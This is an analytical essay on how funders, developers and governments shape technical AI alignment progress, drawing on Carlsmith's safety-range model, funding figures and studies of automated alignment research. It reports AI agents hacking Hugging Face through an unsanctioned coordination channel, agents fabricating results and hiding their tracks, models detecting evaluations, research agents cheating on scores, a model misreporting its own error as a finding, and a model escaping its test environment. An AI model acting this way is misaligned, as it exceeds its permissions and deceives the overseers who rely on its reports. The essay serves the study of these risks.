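# How institutional competence affects progress on technical AI alignment

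## What does it mean for institutions to shape technical alignment?

Technical AI alignment is the research and engineering meant to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do some of it. Institutions pay the researchers, set the deadlines for releasing models, and decide whether to act on worrying results. Researchers disagree about how much alignment research depends on institutions doing these jobs well. Some think better-run institutions would contribute a lot to solving alignment, while others think the field needs new ideas that good management can't produce on demand.

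Researchers use "alignment" loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as building or changing AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work leans towards behaviour. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts technical alignment, where a system faithfully carries out its operator's intentions, with a broader "sociotechnical" alignment that also asks whose intentions those are and whose interests they serve. The narrow sense is the one that matters here, and it is compatible with bad outcomes, since a system that faithfully helps a dictator is technically aligned.

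A failure of alignment occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when a group of its AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not sanctioned, to coordinate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the episode over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. One agent understood what its developers wanted but did something else. In reasoning quoted in Großmann (2026), *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, it noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope and then went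 on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

There were other cases. A METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The report drew on internal models and unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some agents fabricated results and some tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

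An incident like the Hugging Face hack raises technical questions, such as why the agents treated their peers' conduct as permission and what training would have changed that. It also raises governance questions that no training method can answer, such as who was supposed to be watching, who had the authority to stop the work, and whether outsiders would ever hear of it. Governance is the set of rules, incentives and decision procedures, inside companies and in law, that determine how developers build and release AI. Institutional competence is the ability of companies, funders and governments to notice a risk, fund work on it, and act on the results. A country can have extensive governance but little competence, for example if its law requires safety reports that no official reads.

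### Civilizational adequacy

People who argue about AI risk often discuss competence in terms of "civilizational adequacy," meaning whether society as a whole responds to a problem as well as the problem requires. The vocabulary comes from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. The book is about when one person can expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. It defines adequacy relative to a price, so part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives that cheaply.

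The book's model of how research goes wrong applies fairly directly to alignment. A project needs a researcher and a grantmaker. If researchers compete for citations and grantmakers compete for prestige, a project that brings neither goes undone, even if it would do enormous good and everyone involved would be glad to see it happen. One altruistic researcher can fix this if grantmakers are willing, but when both sides are chasing something else, an altruist on either side finds no partner. Yudkowsky groups the causes of such failures into three kinds: decision-makers don't bear the results of their decisions, people who know better can't convince the decision-makers, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no one gains by being the only one to leave. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017, applied the same standard to organisations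 trying to build human-level AI.

A weakness of the concept, which Yudkowsky admits, is that anyone who is a little less self-critical can argue that any institution is inadequate. A verdict of inadequacy also doesn't show which part of the response fell short, and finding that out requires a model that divides the response into parts.

### Carlsmith's model

The most developed account of solving alignment comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its own capabilities. Carlsmith wants to avoid loss of control, in which AIs go rogue on such a scale, and with so little successful correction, that they become the dominant actors on the planet. Success has two grades. "Victory"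 is avoiding loss of control while gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and "costly non-failure" is avoiding it but giving up some of those benefits.

Whether humanity gets there depends on two things, argues Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. The problem profile is how hard nature has made alignment. It covers technical facts that nobody chose: which kinds of training produce "scheming" (an AI hiding its aims so as to gain power later), which errors in a training signal produce which kinds of misalignment, how much performance an AI loses if its reasoning has to stay readable to humans. The competence profile is how well civilization responds, or more exactly the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid failure. The overall chance of success combines them:

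P(success) = sum over all problem profiles p of P(p) × P(success | p)

Research can improve people's estimates of P(p), but it cannot change how hard the problem is, so practical efforts can only improve the other term. Carlsmith does not conclude that civilization should prepare for every conceivable profile. Someone who insists on provably safe AI may neglect cruder methods that would have worked. Someone who plans for a world where any old phone can run a hostile superintelligence will end up proposing a very coercive world government. But Carlsmith is equally critical of plans under which everyone dies if the problem turns out to be hard.

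Competence in this model has three main components, which Carlsmith calls security factors. He defines them in terms of a developer's capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range, which is the most powerful AI it can build and use safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It widens the safety range. Alignment research belongs here, and so does work that limits what a misbehaving AI could do, such as hardening the world's computer systems against it.
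- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast where the frontier and the range lie. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when going on would be unsafe. It can come from a developer's own caution, from agreements between developers, from laws, from limits on computing power, or from protest and public wariness.

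Besides these, a civilization has a catch-all backdrop capacity, which is how well it functions in general, from its wealth and the health of its people to the quality of its public debate, courts and government. In the companion essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes this capacity's influence on the risk as diffuse and doubts that safety efforts should aim at it directly.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the walls are coated in slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat-lamp melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), but the party also needs the self-control to wait until the lamp has melted the slime (restraint), because otherwise they will die even if the lamp is excellent.

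### Two developers on a numerical scale

Carlsmith's diagrams have no numbers, but invented ones make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, has a capability frontier of 40 points and a safety range of 50. Each year its frontier rises by 10 points and its safety range by 5, so the margin between them starts at 10 points and shrinks by 5 a year. After two years the margin is zero, and after three Alder is running a 70-point system with a safety range of 65. Alder's safety researchers made steady progress throughout, but too slowly to keep up with its capabilities.

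Suppose Alder now exercises restraint. From the second year it lets the frontier rise only as fast as the safety range, so the two stay level indefinitely. This works only if Alder measures its safety range accurately. If its tests overestimate the range by 8 points, Alder slows down 3.6 years in, when its frontier is at 76 and its true safety range is at 68. That is about 19 months late, even though Alder sincerely meant to be cautious.

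A second hypothetical developer, Birch, has the same safety range and speed as the first, but its frontier is 10 points behind and it exercises no restraint.

| Year | Safety range (both) | Alder without restraint | Alder with restraint | Birch without restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
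| 5 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 80 |

Alder slows down in year 2, and Birch draws level in year 4. Those two years are Alder's lead time, which is how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. By year 5, Birch is 5 points outside its safety range, so there is an unsafe system in the world even though Alder did everything right.

How Alder uses the two years matters a good deal. Suppose it moves staff onto safety work in year 2, raising the safety range by 8 points a year from then on, and publishes the results. If Birch applies them, it does not reach the edge until year 7, at 100 points. If Alder keeps the work secret, or Birch ignores it, Birch crosses in year 4 as before. This is why Carlsmith counts public research, shared testing tools and enforced norms as part of a civilization's competence, as well as each company's conduct.

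Carlsmith acknowledges in a long footnote that this picture is simplified. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of building it. A reader named John made a sharper criticism in the comments on *AI for AI safety*, arguing that "safety range" is ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which John said no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. Or it could mean the most capable AI the company could deploy safely given how well its people actually coordinate. John also doubted that the safety range and the frontier are distinct enough to need separate names, since most interventions seem to move both. Carlsmith replied that the essays acknowledge many of these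 complications and that a simpler picture was worth the lost detail.

John is right that Carlsmith's "safety range" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more for a question about institutions than for Carlsmith's own purposes. On the idealised reading, the safety range depends only on science, and institutions matter only afterwards. On the realistic reading, it also depends on institutions, so a company that knows how to make a system safe but reliably fails to do so under deadline has a narrow safety range. The realistic reading is the better one to use, because accidents depend on what companies actually do.

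### What counts as progress

In this picture, progress on technical alignment means a wider safety range and a lower alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Papers, grants and headcount are inputs to that progress. Even a very good method does not widen the realistic safety range if no developer uses it.

Nobody can measure the safety range directly, and the obvious substitutes mislead. Test scores are the most obvious, but some models can now tell when they are being tested. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts describing evaluation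 procedures then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A score can apparently rise with no change in how safe the model is in use, so an error like Alder's 8 points is easy to make.

Formal proof does not solve this problem in general. Großmann cites Agarwal's result that a finite set of observations cannot generally certify that a system will stay aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Incident counts are also ambiguous. If METR found 90 incidents next year instead of 44, the cause could be worse alignment, more agents in use, or better detection, which would be an improvement.

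The word "alignment" also causes problems. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a common usage in which a system is aligned if it reliably executes the tasks its users give it. By that definition, making a model better at its tasks is alignment work, and a company could count part of Alder's 10 points a year of capability growth as safety progress. Großmann warns of the opposite mistake. Unless developers specify in advance what they intend, people can relabel almost any harmful outcome as misalignment after the fact, which makes the term untestable.

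### Four channels and a rival hypothesis

Institutions can affect technical alignment through at least four channels, each acting on a different part of the model. Funding determines how many people and how much computing power work on safety, and therefore how fast the safety range widens. Delay slows the capability frontier while safety work continues, and Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this helps because safety progress takes time. Racing shortens lead time and makes any alignment tax harder to bear, so it weakens restraint, and it can pull staff and computing power away from safety. The working conditions of safety teams (whether researchers can access the models, say what they find and keep their jobs) affect both safety progress and risk evaluation.

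The model also has a gap between risk evaluation and restraint. John asked who does the evaluating, how the results reach the people who decide, and why those people would act on them. Carlsmith agreed that the model does not specify this but thought that adding it would be too much detail. It would be if a developer were a single mind, but companies are made up of many people.

All of this assumes that competence is a large part of what is missing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* bluntly states this belief, arguing that far fewer people work on the problem than outsiders imagine and that it is solvable "if we get our act together". The rival hypothesis is that progress depends mainly on ideas and on how hard the problem is.

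The pessimistic form of this view has serious defenders. A commenter on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why alignment is difficult, took his main complaint to be that almost nobody else discovers new items for the list. If that is the bottleneck, a funder could double the number of alignment researchers without gaining any more who can do this. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, go further. In a January 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, they held that people at today's level of intelligence should not work on technical alignment, and that the first task is to find ways to make people smarter. The optimistic form reaches a similar conclusion about institutions, but on the assumption that the problem is much easier. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at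 around 5%, disputes Yudkowsky's technical arguments one by one. If the problem is that mild, fairly ordinary institutions may be good enough.

In the terms of Carlsmith's formula, both forms put most of the probability on problem profiles where civilization would fail or succeed whether or not institutions behaved better. Competence matters to the extent that probability belongs on the profiles in between, and nobody knows how much does. The ideas view, though, depends on institutions more than it first appears to. The institute's own strategy needs a long global pause, which is about the most demanding act of restraint anyone has proposed. And if AI systems come to do much of the alignment research, the supply of ideas will depend partly on how much of that labour companies assign to safety.

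Decent evidence supports the competence view for the harms that AI causes today. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. They describe the science on AI-generated sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, and say the main constraint is standardisation and adoption. But for systems far more capable than people, nobody yet has a method that a competent institution could adopt, so the rival hypothesis is much harder to dismiss for those systems.

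## How does funding turn into alignment progress?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and will probably give about $250 million in 2026. The table shows estimates as of August 2026, in millions of dollars.

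| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

Two smaller funds, AISTOF and the Long-Term Future Fund, give roughly $10 million and $3 million a year, respectively. Including them, the total is about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026.

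Those totals overstate what goes to alignment. They cover every kind of AI safety work, including policy and training programmes, and they include some dollars twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations from half a year. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in 2025, according to The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates putting more safety money into politics. That is about a third of the funder's AI safety total.

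Governments add smaller sums. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set up the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent research. OpenAI, which describes the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, contributed about £5.6 million of that. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. Another British agency, ARIA, has allocated £59 million to a programme on mathematically verified AI safety. These are programme totals, so they can't be added directly to the yearly figures above.

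Company spending is the main unknown. Frontier developers employ many of the field's researchers, but there is no reliable public estimate of what they spend on safety.

### How this compares with capabilities

Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 22 times the philanthropic total. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's computers also serve its paying customers and its safety researchers, and much of the philanthropic money isn't spent on research.

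Counting people is a fairer way to measure safety's share of AI research. About 1,250 people worldwide worked as AI safety researchers in 2025, or at most one for every 300 AI researchers and engineers. Safety's share of AI publications was about ten times higher, at 3.3% in 2023, or one in 30, presumably because the count of papers uses a very broad definition of safety. By either measure, safety is a small part of the field, and alignment is only part of safety.

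### From a grant to a result

Imagine that a funder gives $5 million to a new nonprofit, Cedar, to find out why AI models deceive their users.

Cedar first needs people. According to The Counterfactual, most senior machine-learning researchers working on capabilities earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. At those rates, Cedar's grant would pay one such researcher for five to ten years, with nothing left for computers. Cedar can offer less and appeal to the importance of the work, but experienced people are scarce at any salary. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026, says the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks on spending money, and concedes that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage. If Cedar hires its lead scientist from another safety group, the field gains much less than Cedar does.

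Junior researchers are easier to find, but they need mentors. Much of research skill is knowing which experiments to run and which theorems to try to prove, and people learn this by working for a long time under someone who already has that skill. Each mentor can supervise only a few people well, and does less research while supervising them. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and worries that this will hurt them. Operations staff are also scarce. The Counterfactual complains that the major fellowships all train researchers, while the first programme for the managers, recruiters and fundraisers that Cedar also needs will take only 15 to 30 people in its first cohort.

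Computing power is the easiest thing for Cedar to buy. A lot of useful work uses small open models and costs little. Work on the largest models costs far more, and OpenAI argues that frontier developers are in a unique position to do it. Safety teams at those companies depend on the computing power that management allots them.

Money doesn't reliably buy access to models. Resolution expects developers to hold back some of their strongest models from wide release for long periods, and to ask for serious security before sharing them with outsiders. Sometimes a developer will share the decision about who gets access. Even released models can be awkward to use for alignment research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on a set of professional tasks, lists alignment, cybersecurity and biology as domains where the models' safety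 filters sometimes block a task. A researcher who studies deception has to ask for deceptive behaviour, which can look a lot like misuse.

Finally, someone has to judge quality, once before the grant and again when Cedar publishes. Few people can judge alignment research well, and Coefficient Giving thinks this shortage is the main constraint on its grantmaking.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a shortage of grantmakers severely limits AI safety work. He estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that makes its own grants, has had the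 same problem on a smaller scale. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more.

Muehlhauser's readers were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who distribute millions after a month or two of work, and asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Muehlhauser answered that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because it is waiting for review. He added that most of the new staff time would go into "active" grantmaking, in which the funder identifies a missing organisation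 and recruits someone to found it. This takes much more labour per dollar than answering applications.

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and about 50 of them are full-time grantmakers, there is one grantmaker for every 28 people. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio should count everyone who would work in the field if someone funded them. No one knows how many people that is. The hiring round drew over 1,500 applications, and Coefficient Giving rejected most of them at an early stage.

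Aaron Scher asked in a comment what a funder should do when it has plenty of money but few strong applicants. Hiring more grantmakers helps only if active grantmaking works, and Scher had not seen strong enough evidence to settle whether it does. Muehlhauser says active grantmaking has gone well so far, but a funder's view of its own successes is weak evidence. So the field lacks people whom Coefficient Giving trusts to create new organisations, which is a narrower shortage than a lack of people who can recognise a decent grant.

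Open Philanthropy does have reason to investigate grants carefully, though. In March 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. This one grant made up most of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety that year. Whatever the grant did for safety, OpenAI went on to become one of the leading frontier developers.

### Can the field absorb billions?

The Counterfactual argues that funding can't turn into alignment progress because the field has only a few thousand people. It says billions of dollars should instead go into mass media and politics, where firms and campaigns already know how to spend the money.

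In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old organisation, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports. The commitment was larger than the total the funder's technical team gave out in all of 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

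This refutes the strong version of the claim. A funder can quickly put $100 million or more into technical alignment, and Resolution hopes eventually to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if its methods work. A few organisations of that size would absorb billions.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, so the grant, if paid in full, comes to between $2 million and $4 million per person. Even generous salaries can't plausibly account for all of that, and much of the rest will buy computing power, including the use of AI models as research labour. Many of the first researchers were already doing alignment research, either on the UK institute's alignment team or at Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The grant's contribution is therefore whatever they achieve together, with far more computing power, beyond what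 they would have achieved separately. Resolution has not yet published a major result by which to judge that contribution.

Rapid AI progress can also force a well-funded programme to change its goal. ARIA's £59 million programme, which had about 50 mathematicians and engineers, aimed to build a "guardian" AI that would check mathematically that another AI's actions were harmless before allowing them. AI capabilities advanced faster than expected, so in November 2025 ARIA dropped the prototype and turned to making verification tools for others, which may still prove valuable.

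There is a little evidence on whether returns fall as spending grows. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who wrote that his team had tripled its headcount and its grants in a year, with about the same distribution of impact per dollar. If that's right, the field was far from saturated at 2025 spending levels. But Hazell was judging his own team's work, mostly before the results were known.

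### Who decides what researchers work on

Researchers in a field with one dominant funder tend to study what that funder likes. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), its call for technical proposals, lists 21 research areas, with a star next to its favourites and a dagger next to topics for which applicants face a high bar. Researchers who need a salary can adjust their work to match these preferences.

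Some researchers complain that these incentives, together with the jobs on offer, push people away from ambitious work. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical, and that someone who joins a company to try something else will find it hard not to switch to urgent problems with current models. Theoretical research outside the companies has had little money. The Alignment Research Center, which tries to estimate mathematically how often a model would do something catastrophic, has six to ten researchers and runs on about $500,000 a year. CORAL, which is developing a mathematical theory of how agents learn values, has about $100,000.

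Funders have some good replies. Anyone spending a limited budget must rank topics, and publishing the ranking is more honest than applying it silently. Some grantmakers value ambition above all. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits technical funding to work that might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The Alignment Project funds work in complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. Coefficient Giving made its largest technical grant to an organisation whose purpose is to combine theory with experiments.

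Grants also influence what researchers work on less than critics suppose. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes internally, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while publicly itemised grants for the topic came to only about $1 million. Companies and universities must have paid for most of the research. By late 2026 the complaint about timid grants looks weaker than it once did, but the complaint about jobs is still serious because companies employ so many of the researchers and have products to ship.

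A newer worry is where the donors' wealth comes from. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan reports that Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation holds about $180 billion in equity. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

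The dependence of alignment funding on AI share prices is partly harmless. If shares fall because AI progress has slowed, alignment researchers have more time and need the money less urgently. But shares also fall when interest rates rise or investors lose patience, and then funding shrinks even though the work is just as urgent. A foundation that holds AI shares also has a conflict of interest, because it would lose money if its grantees found a good reason to halt development. The OpenAI Foundation says it will pay for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic safety research, under the direction of OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

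One way to stop a company from favouring convenient projects is to have someone else choose which projects its money funds. OpenAI says its money for the Alignment Project only increases the number of proposals that the existing process can fund, and that it has no influence on which ones. Under this kind of arrangement, a company can still give less the next year.

### Buying research from machines

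Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, could reduce the number of steps between a grant and its results. A funder who can buy competent research by the hour no longer needs to wait for new researchers to be trained.

The best evidence that this can work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents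 shared their results and built on each other's code.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

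For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same tests. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, excluding chips, less than the $1,200 one researcher could earn for a single idea.

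The contest favored the agents, since the humans got one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But a funder would be paying for that ability to try many methods cheaply. Runs that began from a researcher's proposal did only about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best recipe used only about 2,400 training examples.

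People, not the agents, chose which ten failures to measure and validated the tests. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not generalise. 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, which was the dominant one in the literature, so this kind of automation could narrow the field further. In 39 of 1,601 attempts the agents cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

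### Which kind of task is alignment?

AI systems now solve famous problems whose answers can be checked. For instance, AI has disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. AI systems do worse where quality is a matter of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, by the standards it applies to its own employees. The best models met 65% of those standards in October 2026. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for its test models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

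In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A second test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), provisionally answers no, and a third, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reaches a similar conclusion from a small sample that is still growing. These results may not hold for long at the current pace of AI progress.

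*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Alignment includes both kinds. Raising a model's score on an honesty test is crisp, but deciding whether the test measures honesty, and whether the result will hold for a more capable model in the real world, is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI that learns from human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

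Bowkis and colleagues worry that, even if the AI isn't hostile, honest but flawed automated research could add up to a convincing argument that a dangerous system is safe. In most sciences, researchers eventually find such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. With a sufficiently powerful AI, researchers might discover the error only by deploying the system.

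The fuzzy task that matters most to a funder is adding up evidence. Suppose ten studies each test whether a model is scheming. An honest model always passes, while a schemer passes each test half the time. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of scheming and treats the studies as independent will put the chance at about 0.1% after ten passes. Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a schemer passes every test if it is false. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mechanism. It limits what funding can achieve, because ten more studies that rely on the same assumption would still leave the chance at about 9%.

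Automated research makes this problem worse in some ways, since copies of one model share training and blind spots, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can review them. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four people who wrote this critique, later helped found Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation. They want to make more of alignment crisp. Mathematical proofs are easier to check than interpretations of experiments, so theory can filter out bad automated work, and experiments can then catch theories that don't describe real systems. Resolution says that its proofs will concern simplified models of AI, and that it isn't confident automation will work in time.

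On this evidence, automation will probably speed up safety progress on failures that people can already measure. It will do less for risk evaluation, where most of the fuzzy judgements are, so a developer could end up with a wider safety range but no better idea of where it ends. This matters for funders because the choice of study can matter more than the number of studies. In the example above, a single study that cut the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 2% would cut the risk of scheming from 9% to about 2%. No number of further studies that relied on the old assumption could do that. Designing such a study requires noticing an assumption that all the existing work shares, and current models are still poor at that kind of research.

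## What does delaying a powerful model buy for alignment?

Some research takes time no matter how much funding it has, and the most direct way to get that time is to delay the next model. Developers and governments can do this in several ways, which allow different kinds of alignment work.

The mildest form of delay is to postpone a release. The developer keeps the trained model in-house while staff test it and try to train away any dangerous behaviour they find. This doesn't slow the capability frontier, since unreleased models count towards it, and staff can use the new model to build its successor. Postponing a release also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

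In a limited release, the developer first gives the model to a few chosen users. The developer sees how the model behaves on real work, and people who defend computer systems get a head start on attackers. Outside alignment researchers benefit only if they are among the chosen users or the developer shares what it learns.

A developer that pauses a training run stops advancing the frontier. Researchers can then study the half-trained model, change what the training rewards, and run alignment experiments on the idle chips. An international slowdown, in which rival countries hold back together, could last for years, long enough to develop a new training method, find out that it doesn't work, and try another. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures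 the time, and two to nine months if a leading company can use only its own lead over competitors.

### Serial and parallel work

How much a delay helps depends on whether the missing research is parallel or serial. Work is parallel if more people can finish it sooner by dividing it up, such as testing 200 models for sycophancy. It is serial if each step needs the result of the one before. For example, nobody can test a theory of why models scheme until someone has thought of it, which may not happen until an earlier theory has failed.

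Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this distinction in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He thinks alignment needs a lot of serial work, which makes calendar time scarcer than labour. If so, a safety researcher who speeds up capabilities a little to finish some parallel alignment work sooner has probably made a bad trade, because the parallel work wasn't what limited the field's progress.

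In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. People without it have to find the ideas first, which can take decades even when the ideas are very simple. For example, each unit of a neural network applies a small piece of arithmetic, called an activation function, to its input. For decades most researchers used a curve called the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Its replacement was max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

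The example supports delay less than it seems to. Kunihiko Fukushima used max(x, 0) in a neural network in 1969, but the function became standard only about forty years later, when computers were fast enough to train deep networks and researchers could see how much it helped. For much of that time, researchers had no system on which the idea mattered. If alignment is like that, people who spend a century working with weak models may never write the textbook.

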